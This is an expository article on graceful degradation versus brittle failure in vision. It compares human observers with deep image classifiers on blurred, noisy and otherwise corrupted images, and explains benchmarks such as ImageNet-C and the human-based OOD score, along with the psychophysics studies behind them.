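# Graceful degradation in human vision and brittle failure in deep networks

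## What does it mean for vision to degrade gracefully?

A system degrades gracefully if its performance falls gradually as conditions worsen and does not differ widely between kinds of damage. Vision scientists borrowed the term "graceful degradation" from engineering in the 1970s, and researchers now use it to compare human sight with deep networks, which are layered computer models that learn to recognise objects from examples. Its opposite is brittle failure, a sharp loss of performance after a small or unfamiliar change in the input.

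A driver approaching a road sign in thickening fog loses its details in stages. First she can't read the distances in small type, then the place names. For a while she can still tell from the outline that it is a direction sign and not a speed limit. Eventually she sees only a grey patch, and she slows down. A camera system might read the sign perfectly through most of this, better than she does, and then mistake it for a different sign when the fog gets slightly thicker. The two could still have the same average accuracy over the whole range of fog.

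### From damaged machines to damaged images

Builders of dependable computers first aimed for strict fault tolerance, which is more demanding than graceful degradation because the user must notice nothing when a part fails. SAPO, which Antonín Svoboda built in Czechoslovakia in 1951, used threefold redundancy and a vote to catch memory errors. Similarly, a building with a backup generator delivers the same voltage to its sockets when the grid fails. A gracefully degrading system keeps working, but less well. The lifts run slower, or a video service short of bandwidth sends a coarser picture. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, a paper on dependable computing, proposes a way to measure this. Its model groups components into subsystems and measures how well the whole system works under many combinations of component failure, so surviving the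 one fault the designers anticipated is not enough.

In these cases the fault lies inside the system. In vision the problem is more often outside it, such as fog or a blurred photograph, but the same phrase came to cover both. Karl Lashley's 1929 findings on brain damage concern internal faults. He found that removing tissue tended to lower performance generally rather than delete a single skill or concept. The connectionists of the 1980s, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units, claimed that their models tolerated both kinds of problem. *Imperfect patterns* (Coyne, 2023) quotes Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton as writing that their model's recall of stored patterns "degrades gracefully" both when the input is poor and when the network is damaged. Such a network spreads each stored pattern over many connections, so destroying some of them makes every pattern a little worse but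 erases none, whereas a bug in a conventional program can stop it outright.

In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton began by observing that people were far better than machines at perceiving objects in natural scenes, and offered neural networks as a more human alternative to conventional software. Researchers now often cite the descendants of those networks as examples of brittle failure. The two claims are compatible, because retrieving a stored pattern from a partial cue is a much narrower task than recognising an object in a photograph the network has never processed.

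Psychologists came to the subject through the study of attention and effort. In a 1975 paper summarised by Smith (2003) in *Course Handout*, Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow distinguished two limits on a mental task. A task is resource-limited as long as more effort or memory would improve performance. It becomes data-limited once a person has done all the processing possible and only better information would help. A driver can read a sign in light fog by looking longer, but in dense fog looking longer doesn't help. Norman and Bobrow held that most processes have both regions. In their idealised curve of performance against resources, nothing happens below a minimum of resources, then performance jumps, and after that it climbs. Performance on the same task can therefore change suddenly as one factor varies and gradually as another does. Experiments with damaged images mostly concern the data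 limit, since the damage removes information that effort can't restore.

The most explicit statement of the idea for vision came from David Marr, a theorist at MIT. *Early Processing of Visual Information* (Marr, 1975) set out four principles for designing complex symbolic information-processing systems, alongside a computational theory of early vision. In Marr's later formulation, the principle of graceful degradation requires a process with poor data to deliver part of the answer wherever possible. He regarded this as a condition of continuity between stages, so that a rough two-dimensional description extracted from a drawing should be enough for a program to produce a rough three-dimensional one. He paired it with a principle of least commitment, which forbids steps the process may later have to undo, and he thought any serious candidate for an early visual process should probably satisfy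 both.

Marr's theory of stereo vision shows how a process might degrade gracefully. In the theory, the visual system first matches blurred versions of the two eyes' images, which gives it a rough map of depth. It then uses that map as the starting point for matching at finer scales. If fine detail is missing, it still has the rough map.

Marr's principle concerns partial answers, but "graceful degradation" now usually has a looser meaning. Dix, in *graceful degradation*, a glossary entry for an artificial-intelligence textbook, applies the term to any algorithm or system that gets only slowly or marginally worse when things go wrong, for instance on unexpected input. The difference matters here because most tests of image recognition give no credit for partial answers. For example, "some kind of direction sign" counts as a miss if the correct response was the name of a town.

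### Classifiers, corruptions and severity

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. To train one, engineers assemble a large set of correctly labeled pictures, the training set, and run them through the network in batches. The early outputs are close to random. After each batch, an algorithm calculates how much each of the network's weights contributed to the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the training set, the engineers freeze the weights and test the network on pictures they held back from training. Accuracy is the share of those test pictures that the network labels correctly.

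The final stage of a typical classifier scores every label on its list. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and add up to one. The classifier outputs the label with the largest value, and people often use that value as a measure of confidence.

An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, analyse a task with sixteen categories, where chance is 1 in 16, or 6.25%. An accuracy of 50% on badly damaged pictures in this task shows that the viewer still recognises many of them, though the same score on a two-way choice would be no better than guessing.

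The held-back test pictures usually come from the same source as the training set, so a high score on them doesn't guarantee a high score on pictures taken in fog. To test how well recognition holds up, experimenters apply a corruption, which is a controlled change to the image, and vary its strength, or severity. Low-pass filtering removes fine detail and leaves a blur, while high-pass filtering does roughly the reverse and leaves edges. Other corruptions add noise or reduce contrast. The data that Xu and colleagues analyse contain 65 conditions, each one corruption at one severity, with four human participants per condition. Human accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on undamaged images in 58 conditions and was significantly above chance in 54. Corruption therefore usually reduced people's accuracy, but not to chance, though four participants are a small sample for judging any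 single condition.

Severity is hard to compare across corruptions because each is measured in its own units. A low-pass setting of 40 makes a picture look unrecognisable to people, but the same number would be meaningless on a contrast scale. Even within one corruption, equal steps in the setting need not be equal steps in difficulty, so a curve of accuracy against severity can look gentle or steep partly because of which settings the experimenter chose.

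Xu and colleagues compare three families of model. Convolutional networks apply small filters across the whole image, and later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so local patterns such as edges build up into larger ones. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the start. Vision-language models learn from images together with text, and can classify an image by scoring how well it fits a written description of each category. Convolutional networks and vision transformers differ in architecture, whereas vision-language models differ from both in their training and usually use one of those two architectures to process images. If a vision-language model performs better than the others, the reason may be the text, the larger and more varied set of images it was trained on, or the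 architecture.

### Four properties under one phrase

"Graceful degradation" covers at least four things that a person might want from a visual system. One is that accuracy falls by modest steps as a corruption becomes more severe. Another is that blur and noise of about equal difficulty for people, or any other kinds of corruption matched in this way, reduce the system's accuracy about equally. People also tend to mean that mistakes remain intelligible and that the observer has some awareness that perception has become unreliable. The driver in the fog has all four, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse.

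A classifier can easily have a gentle slope without being even, or the reverse. One classifier might lose accuracy in small, regular steps under both blur and noise, but lose ten points in total under the blur and fifty under a noise that people find no harder. Its accuracy never drops suddenly, but its failure is very uneven. Another might stay at 95% under every corruption up to a certain level of difficulty, then drop to chance on all of them together. Its failure is even, but it would be risky to rely on near that level.

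Neither property describes which mistakes occur. Most people can understand why a blurred truck would be called a car but not why it would be called an oven, yet each error counts as one miss. Xu and colleagues note that for people, too, two corruptions may lower accuracy by the same amount while producing quite different patterns of error. They also found that agreement between people in which images they got wrong was much lower under the most extreme corruptions, where human accuracy was at chance. Human mistakes are intelligible only while the picture still shows something that can be mistaken for something else. Even an intelligible mistake can be as harmful as a bizarre one, as when a driver takes a blurred pedestrian for a shadow.

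Awareness of unreliability is another separate property. The driver slows down because she can tell that she cannot see. The shares a classifier assigns to the sixteen labels always add up to one, even when the input is pure static. They might be spread evenly, which would serve as a warning, or be concentrated on one label. A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches its rate of correct answers, but it can lose accuracy gradually while its confidence stays the same.

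Some artificial systems do contain a check of this kind. Marr's stereo procedure pairs features in the left image with features in the right, over a limited range of depths. If the surface lies within that range, nearly every feature finds a partner. If the surface lies outside it, only about 70% do, and the difference is large enough for the procedure to reject its own result. Human vision lacks such a check in some situations. Marr suggested that the Ames room may be an example. The room is crooked but built to look rectangular from one viewpoint, and without stereo vision or movement the viewer cannot test the assumption that its corners are right angles. People can therefore be wrong without feeling uncertain. Human vision does well on gradual loss, but that does not make it the standard on all four counts.

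A system can degrade gracefully and still be inaccurate. A program that answers "dog" to every picture, tested on equal numbers of images from sixteen categories, scores 6.25% on clean images and under every corruption at every severity. Its slope is flat and its evenness is perfect. In a more realistic case, a classifier that declines from 60% to 50% degrades more gently than one that declines from 98% to 70%, but it is less accurate throughout. Interpreting a slope therefore requires knowing the starting accuracy and the accuracy expected by chance.

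Research on damaged images has mainly compared how steeply and how evenly performance falls in people and networks. In the strict sense, graceful degradation covers only these two properties. Intelligible mistakes and awareness of unreliability have to be measured separately.

### Out of whose distribution?

Machine-learning researchers call the foggy road sign an out-of-distribution (OOD) shift because the image differs from those in the training set while the correct label stays the same. This idea is clear for a model with a fixed training set, since the set is finite and an engineer can in principle search it for fog. Suppose the engineer finds none, so the foggy sign counts as a shift. It would no longer count as one if the engineer added fog to half the training images and retrained the network. Whether an image is out of distribution depends on the training set, so the same photograph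 can be out of distribution for one network and routine for another. Searching a training set of hundreds of millions of web images is laborious, but it would still establish whether the set contains fog.

It is hard to say what the search would be for a person because, as Xu and colleagues point out, people have no finite, controlled training distribution, only a lifetime of varied experience that nobody recorded. An adult driver has seen fog, dusk, rain on a windscreen and bad photocopies. She has probably never seen a high-pass filtered photograph, but she has seen thousands of line drawings, and it is not obvious whether those count as practice. So when people beat a network on blurred pictures, they may have a better way of seeing, or they may just have had more practice with blur.

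Xu and colleagues respond by dropping familiarity as the criterion for people. Their OOD score measures how far human accuracy in each condition falls below accuracy on undamaged images. This puts corruptions controlled by unrelated parameters on a common scale, but it changes what the term means. Thick fog would be far from the clean images because it is hard to see through, even though it is familiar to every driver. A strange but legible edge picture would be close to them, however new it was to the viewer.

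## How can people and networks be compared on degraded images?

Comparing how well people and networks cope with damaged images requires a task that both can do. Hardly anyone can choose among a thousand labels, many of them dog breeds, and a standard network can't take a second look. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues designed a laboratory task around both limits in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). The data behind the OOD score come from a later version of this task. The method is a form of psychophysics, which measures in the laboratory how people's responses change with a controlled stimulus.

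### One trial in the laboratory

A photograph, perhaps blurred or covered in noise, appears in the middle of a screen. After 200 milliseconds, a patch of random noise replaces it for another 200 milliseconds. The participant then clicks on one of 16 categories, which cover five animals (dog, cat, bird, elephant and bear), five vehicles (car, truck, boat, bicycle and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, clock, bottle, knife and keyboard). Psychologists call this a forced choice because a participant who recognised nothing still has to guess.

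The short exposure and the noise patch, known as a mask, are meant to make the comparison fairer. A standard network processes an image in a single forward pass. The brain also has many feedback connections from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and given time it can use them to revise a first impression. People can identify objects in ordinary photographs within 200 milliseconds, during a single eye fixation, so the task gives them about that long before the mask interferes. Geirhos and colleagues claimed only that this reduces feedback as far as psychophysical methods can.

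Three years later, the same laboratory extended the experiments in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), collecting 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Participants sat in a dark chamber, 107 cm from a calibrated screen, and viewed pictures less than 6 cm wide. They first took an eyesight test and did 320 practice trials on undamaged pictures, with a beep for each mistake. After that they got no feedback on single trials, but they could earn a bonus of up to €15 for good scores.

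For 12 of the 17 sets, only four people took part, each classifying more than a thousand images. Testing a few people under tightly controlled conditions gives cleaner measurements than testing many online volunteers, whose screens are unknown and whose attention wanders, but one unusual participant in four can shift the average. Different participants saw different images in 2018, but several people classified the same images in 2021, so mistakes could be compared image by image.

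### A glance or a longer look

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people on *LAION-C*, a set of images with six deliberately artificial corruptions, such as hundreds of small patches pasted over a photograph. Participants could look at each image for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier studies and long enough for several eye movements. They then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

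Viewing time affects what a human accuracy score measures. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that people might do better with more time, and they called their baseline human feedforward performance, meaning roughly what people manage in one pass. A network that beats this baseline has outperformed people who had only a glance at each image. Short exposure probably handicaps people more on damaged images than on clean ones, because they already recognise about nine in ten clean photographs at 200 milliseconds and have little room to improve. If so, it makes human accuracy appear to fall more steeply than it would in ordinary life. In Norman and Bobrow's terms, it adds a resource limit to a task that is mainly about the data limit. The driver in the fog, who can stare at the sign for several seconds, is closer to LAION-C's participants.

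The published results don't reveal the size of this effect, since the studies also used different corruptions and partly different categories. To measure it, experimenters would have to show the same damaged images to one group for 200 milliseconds and to another for 2.5 seconds.

People may also improve during a session, while a network with frozen weights cannot. Each LAION-C participant did ten blocks of 60 images, with one type of corruption for five blocks at a time, and so saw 300 images with the same type of corruption. Li and colleagues used other corruptions for the practice images to stop people from adapting in advance, but participants could still learn during the test.

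### From a thousand labels to sixteen

Most of the networks in these experiments had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection that includes over a hundred breeds of dog. Only 227 of those classes belong to one of the 16 everyday categories, and the experimenters ignore the rest. Even if a network gives its highest score to an ignored class such as "jellyfish", they take the highest-scoring of the 16 categories as its answer, so the network also faces a forced choice.

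Geirhos and colleagues described their 2018 procedure as adding the probabilities of all the labels in a category and choosing the category with the largest total. In 2021 they averaged the probabilities instead. The difference can matter on degraded images, because adding favours categories with many labels, especially when the network spreads its probabilities thinly. Suppose a network is shown a very noisy image of an elephant and assigns 0.3% to each of 100 dog breeds and 10% to each of two kinds of elephant. Adding gives "dog", by 30% to 20%, while averaging gives "elephant", by 10% to 0.3%. Averaging is the right rule if all 16 categories are equally likely to begin with, as they are in these tests.

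Geirhos and colleagues could have retrained each network's final layer on the 16 categories. They decided against it because any choice about the training might bias the result, and in one of the networks that layer holds more than half of the weights. Their mapping is lenient in that it doesn't penalize a network for confusing two kinds of terrier, but the human participants didn't have to tell terriers apart either.

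### ImageNet-C and its summary score

Many robustness tests don't include people. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced one of the most widely used, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to held-back ImageNet photographs. Three are types of noise, four are types of blur, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, for a total of 75 conditions, and the network has to choose among all 1,000 labels. Engineers are not supposed to train networks on these corruptions, because the aim is to test performance on unfamiliar damage.

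To summarise the 75 results, Hendrycks and Dietterich start from the error rate, the share of images that a network gets wrong. For each corruption they add up the network's error rates at the five severities. They then divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012:

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + E(c,2) + … + E(c,5)] ÷ [A(c,1) + A(c,2) + … + A(c,5)]

Here E(c,s) is the network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(c,s) is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions:

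mCE = [CE(1) + CE(2) + … + CE(15)] ÷ 15

Researchers usually express it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, scores 76.7.

Dividing a network's error rate by AlexNet's adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog often obscures an object more than a change of brightness does, so equal error rates under the two wouldn't mean equal robustness. But the choice of baseline affects how even a network's performance looks across corruptions, contrary to Hendrycks and Dietterich's remark that any baseline will do. AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption because its errors are divided by themselves, so it looks perfectly even however much its error rates vary. Suppose AlexNet gets 90% of noisy images wrong and 60% of foggy ones. A network that gets 45% wrong on both will score 50 on noise and 75 on fog, and will look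 uneven. Another that gets 45% wrong on noise and 30% on fog will score 50 on both and look even, only because both error rates are half of AlexNet's.

Averaging hides much of the remaining unevenness. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is the mean of scores that range from 57 on brightness to 89 on frosted-glass blur. A network that scores 80 on every corruption has the same mCE as one that scores 60 on ten of them and 120 on the other five. Summing errors across severity levels also hides how abruptly performance declines. Errors of 22, 32, 42, 52 and 62% have the same total as errors of 10, 10, 10, 90 and 90%, although the first series rises steadily and the second jumps at the fourth level. The mCE is a reasonable measure of overall robustness, but it can't distinguish graceful degradation from brittle failure. The 15 separate scores, which Hendrycks and Dietterich publish, are a better starting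 point for studying unevenness.

They also propose a relative mCE, which comes closer to measuring a slope. It subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing, so it measures how far performance drops instead of where it ends up. ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, because its error starts much lower but rises slightly more. The score is still relative to AlexNet and averaged over corruptions. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a paper on a training method, reports the plain average error beside the mCE, which avoids the comparison with AlexNet but not the averaging.

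In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues used people as the reference instead. They squared the difference between a network's accuracy and a person's in each condition, then averaged the squares. Because of the squaring, a 20-point lead under one corruption doesn't cancel a 20-point deficit under another. A network can also get a worse score by outperforming people.

### A scale made from human difficulty

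None of these measures can show whether a given blur is as severe as a given noise, because each corruption's strength is set in its own unit. ImageNet-C and LAION-C number the levels from 1 to 5, but this doesn't give the corruptions a common unit. For example, there is no reason to expect LAION-C's Stickers and Mosaic corruptions to be equally hard at level 3, where Stickers pastes 400 small patches onto the photograph and Mosaic rebuilds the photograph from an 8-by-8 grid of other pictures.

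Li and colleagues tuned the top level of each corruption so that either people or a particular vision transformer would fall to chance. Averaged over all five levels, human accuracy ranged from 29.1% on Stickers to 71.0% on Glitched, which shifts parts of the picture sideways. Because the levels were not matched in difficulty for people, this range alone does not show that human vision fails very unevenly.

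The OOD score that Xu and colleagues propose uses human performance as the unit. People recognise most undamaged images, so their accuracies crowd together near the top of the scale. The first step is therefore to convert each accuracy *a* into its logit, the natural logarithm of *a*/(1 − *a*). An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and the scale stretches out towards 100%. The 28 accuracy values for undamaged images have a mean logit of 2.14, equivalent to just under 90% accuracy, and a standard deviation of 0.28. The score itself is a statistic called Glass's delta:

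OOD score = (mean logit under the corruption − mean logit on clean images) ÷ standard deviation on clean images

If all four participants get 80% of the images right under some blur, the logit of their accuracy is 1.39 and the score is (1.39 − 2.14) ÷ 0.28, or about −2.7. At 50% accuracy the score is −2.14 ÷ 0.28, or about −7.6, and at chance it is about −17.3. The same drop in percentage points can change the score by different amounts. Falling from 90% to 80% lowers it by about 2.9 units, and falling from 80% to 70% lowers it by about 1.9.

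Glass's delta divides only by the standard deviation on clean images. If it used the standard deviation under each corruption, a corruption that affected some people much more than others would get a milder score for that reason alone. But the score still depends on how much these particular participants varied on clean images. In a group with the same mean but twice the standard deviation, an accuracy of 50% would score −3.8 instead of −7.6. The order of the corruptions would be the same, but the two groups' scores wouldn't be comparable.

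Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores and found that four curves fitted best. They call the resulting clusters the reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD regimes. The reference regime covers undamaged and very lightly damaged images. In the near regime, people lose a moderate amount of accuracy. In the far regime, they lose more, at rates that vary with the corruption. The extreme regime contains exactly the conditions in which people were at chance, so it is left out of the comparison between people and networks. Geirhos and colleagues had similarly dropped conditions in which average human accuracy was below 20%.

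The far regime is the most diffuse, probably because few of the tested settings fall in it. The boundaries may therefore depend partly on which severities the original experimenters chose, and a finer series of settings might blur them.

Even so, the score can be used to make comparisons that the raw settings can't. For example, a high-pass setting of 1 and a low-pass setting of 5 lowered people's accuracy by about the same amount. Some evidence suggests that the score also captures more than accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that people's error patterns were more alike within a regime than within a type of corruption, though they caution that some of the similarity in the near regime may be chance, since people made few errors there.

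### The choice of yardstick

Xu and colleagues observe that human accuracy is more stable across corruptions than network accuracy. But matching corruptions on human accuracy guarantees some of that stability. If researchers pick a blur level and a noise level at which people score 80%, human accuracy is the same for both by construction, and only the network's accuracy can differ. This is an inference from how the score works, not a finding of Xu and colleagues.

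| How the settings were chosen | Observer | Accuracy under blur | Accuracy under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People score 80% on both | People | 80% | 80% |
| | Network | 85% | 40% |
| The network scores 60% on both | People | 65% | 90% |
| | Network | 60% | 60% |

Both halves of the table describe the same people and the same network, but the lower half uses stronger blur and weaker noise. The network fails unevenly across the two distortions in the upper half, and people do in the lower half. In both halves, noise harms the network more than it harms people, relative to blur. This comparison doesn't settle which of them is uneven, because that depends on the strengths chosen for blur and noise. Similarly, AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption in ImageNet-C because its own error rates are the baseline.

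The human scale is still right for some purposes. People who rely on a network often judge by eye how bad an image is, so they need to know whether the network might fail badly on a picture that looks only slightly damaged. But a difference measured on that scale is not, by itself, evidence that human vision is inherently more even.

As a safeguard, researchers could set the severities with one group of people and test another. If the second group also scored about 80% on both corruptions, the similar scores would reflect a scale of difficulty that people share, not just the quirks of four participants. Researchers could also set the severities on one network and test the others.

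A neutral comparison would need a measure of severity that doesn't depend on people's or networks' answers. One candidate is how much information about the category survives, meaning how accurately the best possible observer could classify the degraded images. This is better than counting changed pixels, because turning a photograph upside down changes nearly every pixel but destroys no information. Calculating the best possible accuracy exactly would require a complete statistical model of what cats, trucks and the other categories look like. But an experimenter can estimate a lower bound by training a network on images with the same corruption and measuring its accuracy.

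Li and colleagues ran such an experiment, though their aim was to show that their images were solvable. After training on the corruptions, a large vision transformer scored between 93% and 98% on Glitched, Vertical Lines (which redraws the picture in short strokes) and Luminance Checkerboard (which lightens and darkens alternate squares). All three corruptions therefore leave enough information for nearly perfect recognition. People averaged 71%, 44% and 53% on them, respectively, a range of 27 points. Before the extra training, the transformer had scored 70%, 51% and 88%, a range of 37 points. By this rough measure, accuracy varied across corruptions for both people and the network, and somewhat more for the network.

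Three corruptions are too few to establish much, and this yardstick comes from a network, which may use traces in the image that no person could. A better test would train several very different systems on each corruption and take the best score at each severity. It would then compare people with networks that had not trained on the corruptions, at settings where the best score was the same. If the networks' performance still varied more across corruptions than people's did, the choice of a human yardstick could not explain the difference.

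## Do networks still cope worse than people as images get worse?

In 2017 and 2018, networks trained on clean photographs were generally much worse than people at recognizing damaged ones. By 2025 the best models had overtaken people on average, even on corruptions designed to be new to the models. But one model's accuracy could still differ by 40 points between two corruptions that people found about equally hard. Each study tested strong networks of its time, so the early results no longer describe the best models, though they still describe what training on clean images alone produces.

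### Dog breeds under blur and noise

In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) recruited 15 people online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds, at five levels of blur and five of noise. Participants first studied 25 clean examples of each breed, could look at them again during the test, and had no time limit. They averaged 92.9% on clean photographs, after Dodge and Karam discarded the data from one person who scored 8%.

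Three convolutional networks did about as well as people on the clean photographs but far worse on the damaged ones. Dodge and Karam then fine-tuned the networks by training them further on a mixture of clean and damaged photographs. This helped, but people stayed well ahead. People also lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks did the opposite. Both were tested at the same severities, so the choice of severities can't explain this difference.

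The testing procedure may have slightly raised people's scores. Each picture first appeared at its strongest corruption. A participant who got it wrong saw it again later in a milder form, while one who got it right received credit for all the milder forms without seeing them. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would therefore have a 10% chance of credit at the strongest level but a 41% chance at the mildest, since any of five guesses could be right (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). A network that gives the same label every time gains nothing from extra attempts, and under strong corruption the networks trained on clean images did assign most pictures to one or two breeds. This difference remains even though Dodge and Karam tested the networks by the same procedure.

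Dodge and Karam (2017) ran a second study, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, to test whether people had done better because they had unlimited viewing time. Eight people in a laboratory saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement, and chose among eight easy categories such as elephant and butterfly. They scored 99.3% on clean pictures, and the networks scored nearly the same. On corrupted pictures, people again did much better than networks trained on clean images. Fine-tuned networks came close to human scores except at the strongest corruptions. Lucky guesses can't accumulate at the strongest level, so the human lead there is probably real. But a plain cross followed each picture instead of a noise mask, so the brain could keep processing the picture after it vanished.

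### From added noise to twelve corruptions

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) showed each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. For their noise experiment, they converted photographs to greyscale, cut the contrast to 30% and changed the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The width of the noise is the largest possible change in either direction, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

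| Observer | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 | Width at which accuracy is about 46% | Width at which accuracy is about 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

VGG-16 started nine points ahead of people but was 31 points behind them at a noise width of 0.1. It also fell more steeply when the increase in noise is measured in absolute terms, dropping from about 46% to 17% as the width rose by 0.09, while the same drop in people took a rise of 0.25. Proportionally, the noise grew 1.9-fold for VGG-16 and 1.7-fold for people over that drop, so the network's decline was about as gradual as theirs, but it began at noise levels that hardly affected people.

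The same network, VGG-16, kept up with people when Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast without adding noise. At 1% contrast, people were at chance while VGG-16 still scored 17.5%. Its failures were uneven, since it matched or beat people on this corruption but fell far behind them on another. AlexNet and GoogLeNet fell behind people on both.

Under strong noise, each network also gave most pictures the same label, while people still used all 16 categories. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet labelled 92% of pictures "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 62.5% "dog".

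Geirhos and colleagues argued that people's lead was not just a matter of practice, citing their results on eidolons, computer-generated versions of a photograph that keep its general appearance but jumble its parts. On one type of eidolon at medium strength, people scored 75.3% and the networks averaged 38.3%. The team thought it very unlikely that people had much exposure to such images. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the makers of eidolons meant them to resemble objects seen from the corner of the eye, which everyone has a lifetime of practice with.

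The study of 2018 raised the number of corruptions to twelve and the number of trials to 82,880. Geirhos and colleagues also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-152, a much deeper network, and VGG-16 with the slightly deeper VGG-19. People and networks did about equally well on two mild changes, the removal of colour and the swapping of each colour for its opposite. People were more robust on the other ten:

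- Their lead was small for low contrast, for phase noise (which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image) and for power equalisation (which gives every image the same mix of coarse and fine detail).
- It was larger for uniform noise, low-pass filtering, high-pass filtering, rotation and three types of eidolon.

People outperformed three networks of different design on ten of twelve corruptions, which is fairly strong evidence that networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs were generally worse than people at handling corrupted images. It doesn't show whether the networks were incapable of recognising objects in such images or had just never been trained to.

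### Training on damaged pictures

To find out, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks from scratch on damaged photographs. They used a version of ResNet-50 with 16 outputs, one for each category, and about a fifth of the ImageNet training set. Nine networks each trained on one version of the photographs: full colour, greyscale, or one of seven corruptions at randomly varied strength.

These specialised networks consistently beat people by a large margin on the kind of image they had trained on. ResNet-50 could therefore learn to recognise objects through heavy noise or blur better than people could at a glance. Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks had not done this, perhaps because they trained on only 250 photographs, about a thousandth as many as ResNet-50.

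The skill did not carry over to other corruptions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and uniform noise makes every pixel somewhat lighter or darker. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. More generally, training on one corruption helped slightly with a few others and worsened performance on some.

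Geirhos and colleagues then trained nine more networks, each on uniform noise half the time and on one other version of the images the other half. Several did better than the networks trained on a single corruption, even on a few corruptions they had not trained on. But the new networks had also trained for twice as long, and a network trained on uniform noise alone improved with longer training too, so the second corruption may have contributed little.

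Finally, two networks were each trained on eight versions of the images. The first network's training included salt-and-pepper noise, blur and low contrast but not uniform noise, while the second's left out salt-and-pepper noise. Both became accurate on all eight versions they were trained on, so a single network can handle many corruptions at once. But on the noise left out of their training they scored only 11% to 14%, where chance is 6.25% and a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

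The comparison with people is incomplete here because the team collected no human data on salt-and-pepper noise. They judged from informal comparisons that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise, and anyone who looks at the two will probably agree. The experiment also covers only one network design and one way of training it. Still, it is strong evidence that training on several corruptions does not automatically prepare a network for a new one. It also shows that high accuracy on a corruption is hard to interpret without knowing whether the training set contained it.

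### The gap closes on most of the old tests

The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues nearly repeats the 2018 comparison. New participants and 52 models classified images with the same twelve corruptions. The study also added five sets of images that differ from photographs in style instead of quality: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs repainted in the style of an artwork, and "cue conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

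The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets. Of the ten corruptions on which people had led in 2018, they still led only on low-pass filtering. This produces blur, an ordinary camera fault that Dodge and Karam had tested four years earlier. People also remained ahead on sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes and cue conflicts, all of which remove or replace an object's normal texture.

Averaged over all 17 sets, only two of the 52 models were more robust than people. One was a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images. The other, Noisy Student, was a convolutional network trained on 300 million images labelled by another network. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million images with text from the web, was slightly less robust than people.

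The successful models differed from the others mainly in the size of their training sets. Half of the 52 models were standard convolutional networks or vision transformers trained on about a million ImageNet photographs. Among models trained on that amount, vision transformers did better than standard convolutional networks. But conventional designs trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a small transformer trained on one million. Geirhos and colleagues called the benefit of simply adding data "intellectually disappointing". They also said the larger collections might have contained some of the test conditions, such as greyscale or low-contrast pictures.

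Five of the models had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes calculated to fool it. The more strongly they had been trained this way, the more accuracy they lost under ordinary corruptions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees caused a drop of 50%. As with the two kinds of noise, resistance to one kind of change did not predict resistance to another.

The best of the 52 models did better than people on rotated pictures, but rotation is a limited test of unusual viewpoints. Turning a photograph of a chair on its side leaves the same parts in view, while photographing the chair from below hides some parts and reveals others. None of the 17 sets tests this change in viewpoint.

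A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how even its accuracy is across conditions. Noisy Student, for example, had the highest average accuracy of all, well above people's. But when Geirhos and colleagues measured how closely each model followed human accuracy from condition to condition, seven other models came closer. The measure penalized Noisy Student for being much more accurate than people in some conditions.

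People saw the images for the same short time in the 2018 and 2021 studies, so the change between the studies is real, though people might have kept their lead if they had had more time to look.

### Why ImageNet-C stopped being a test of the unfamiliar

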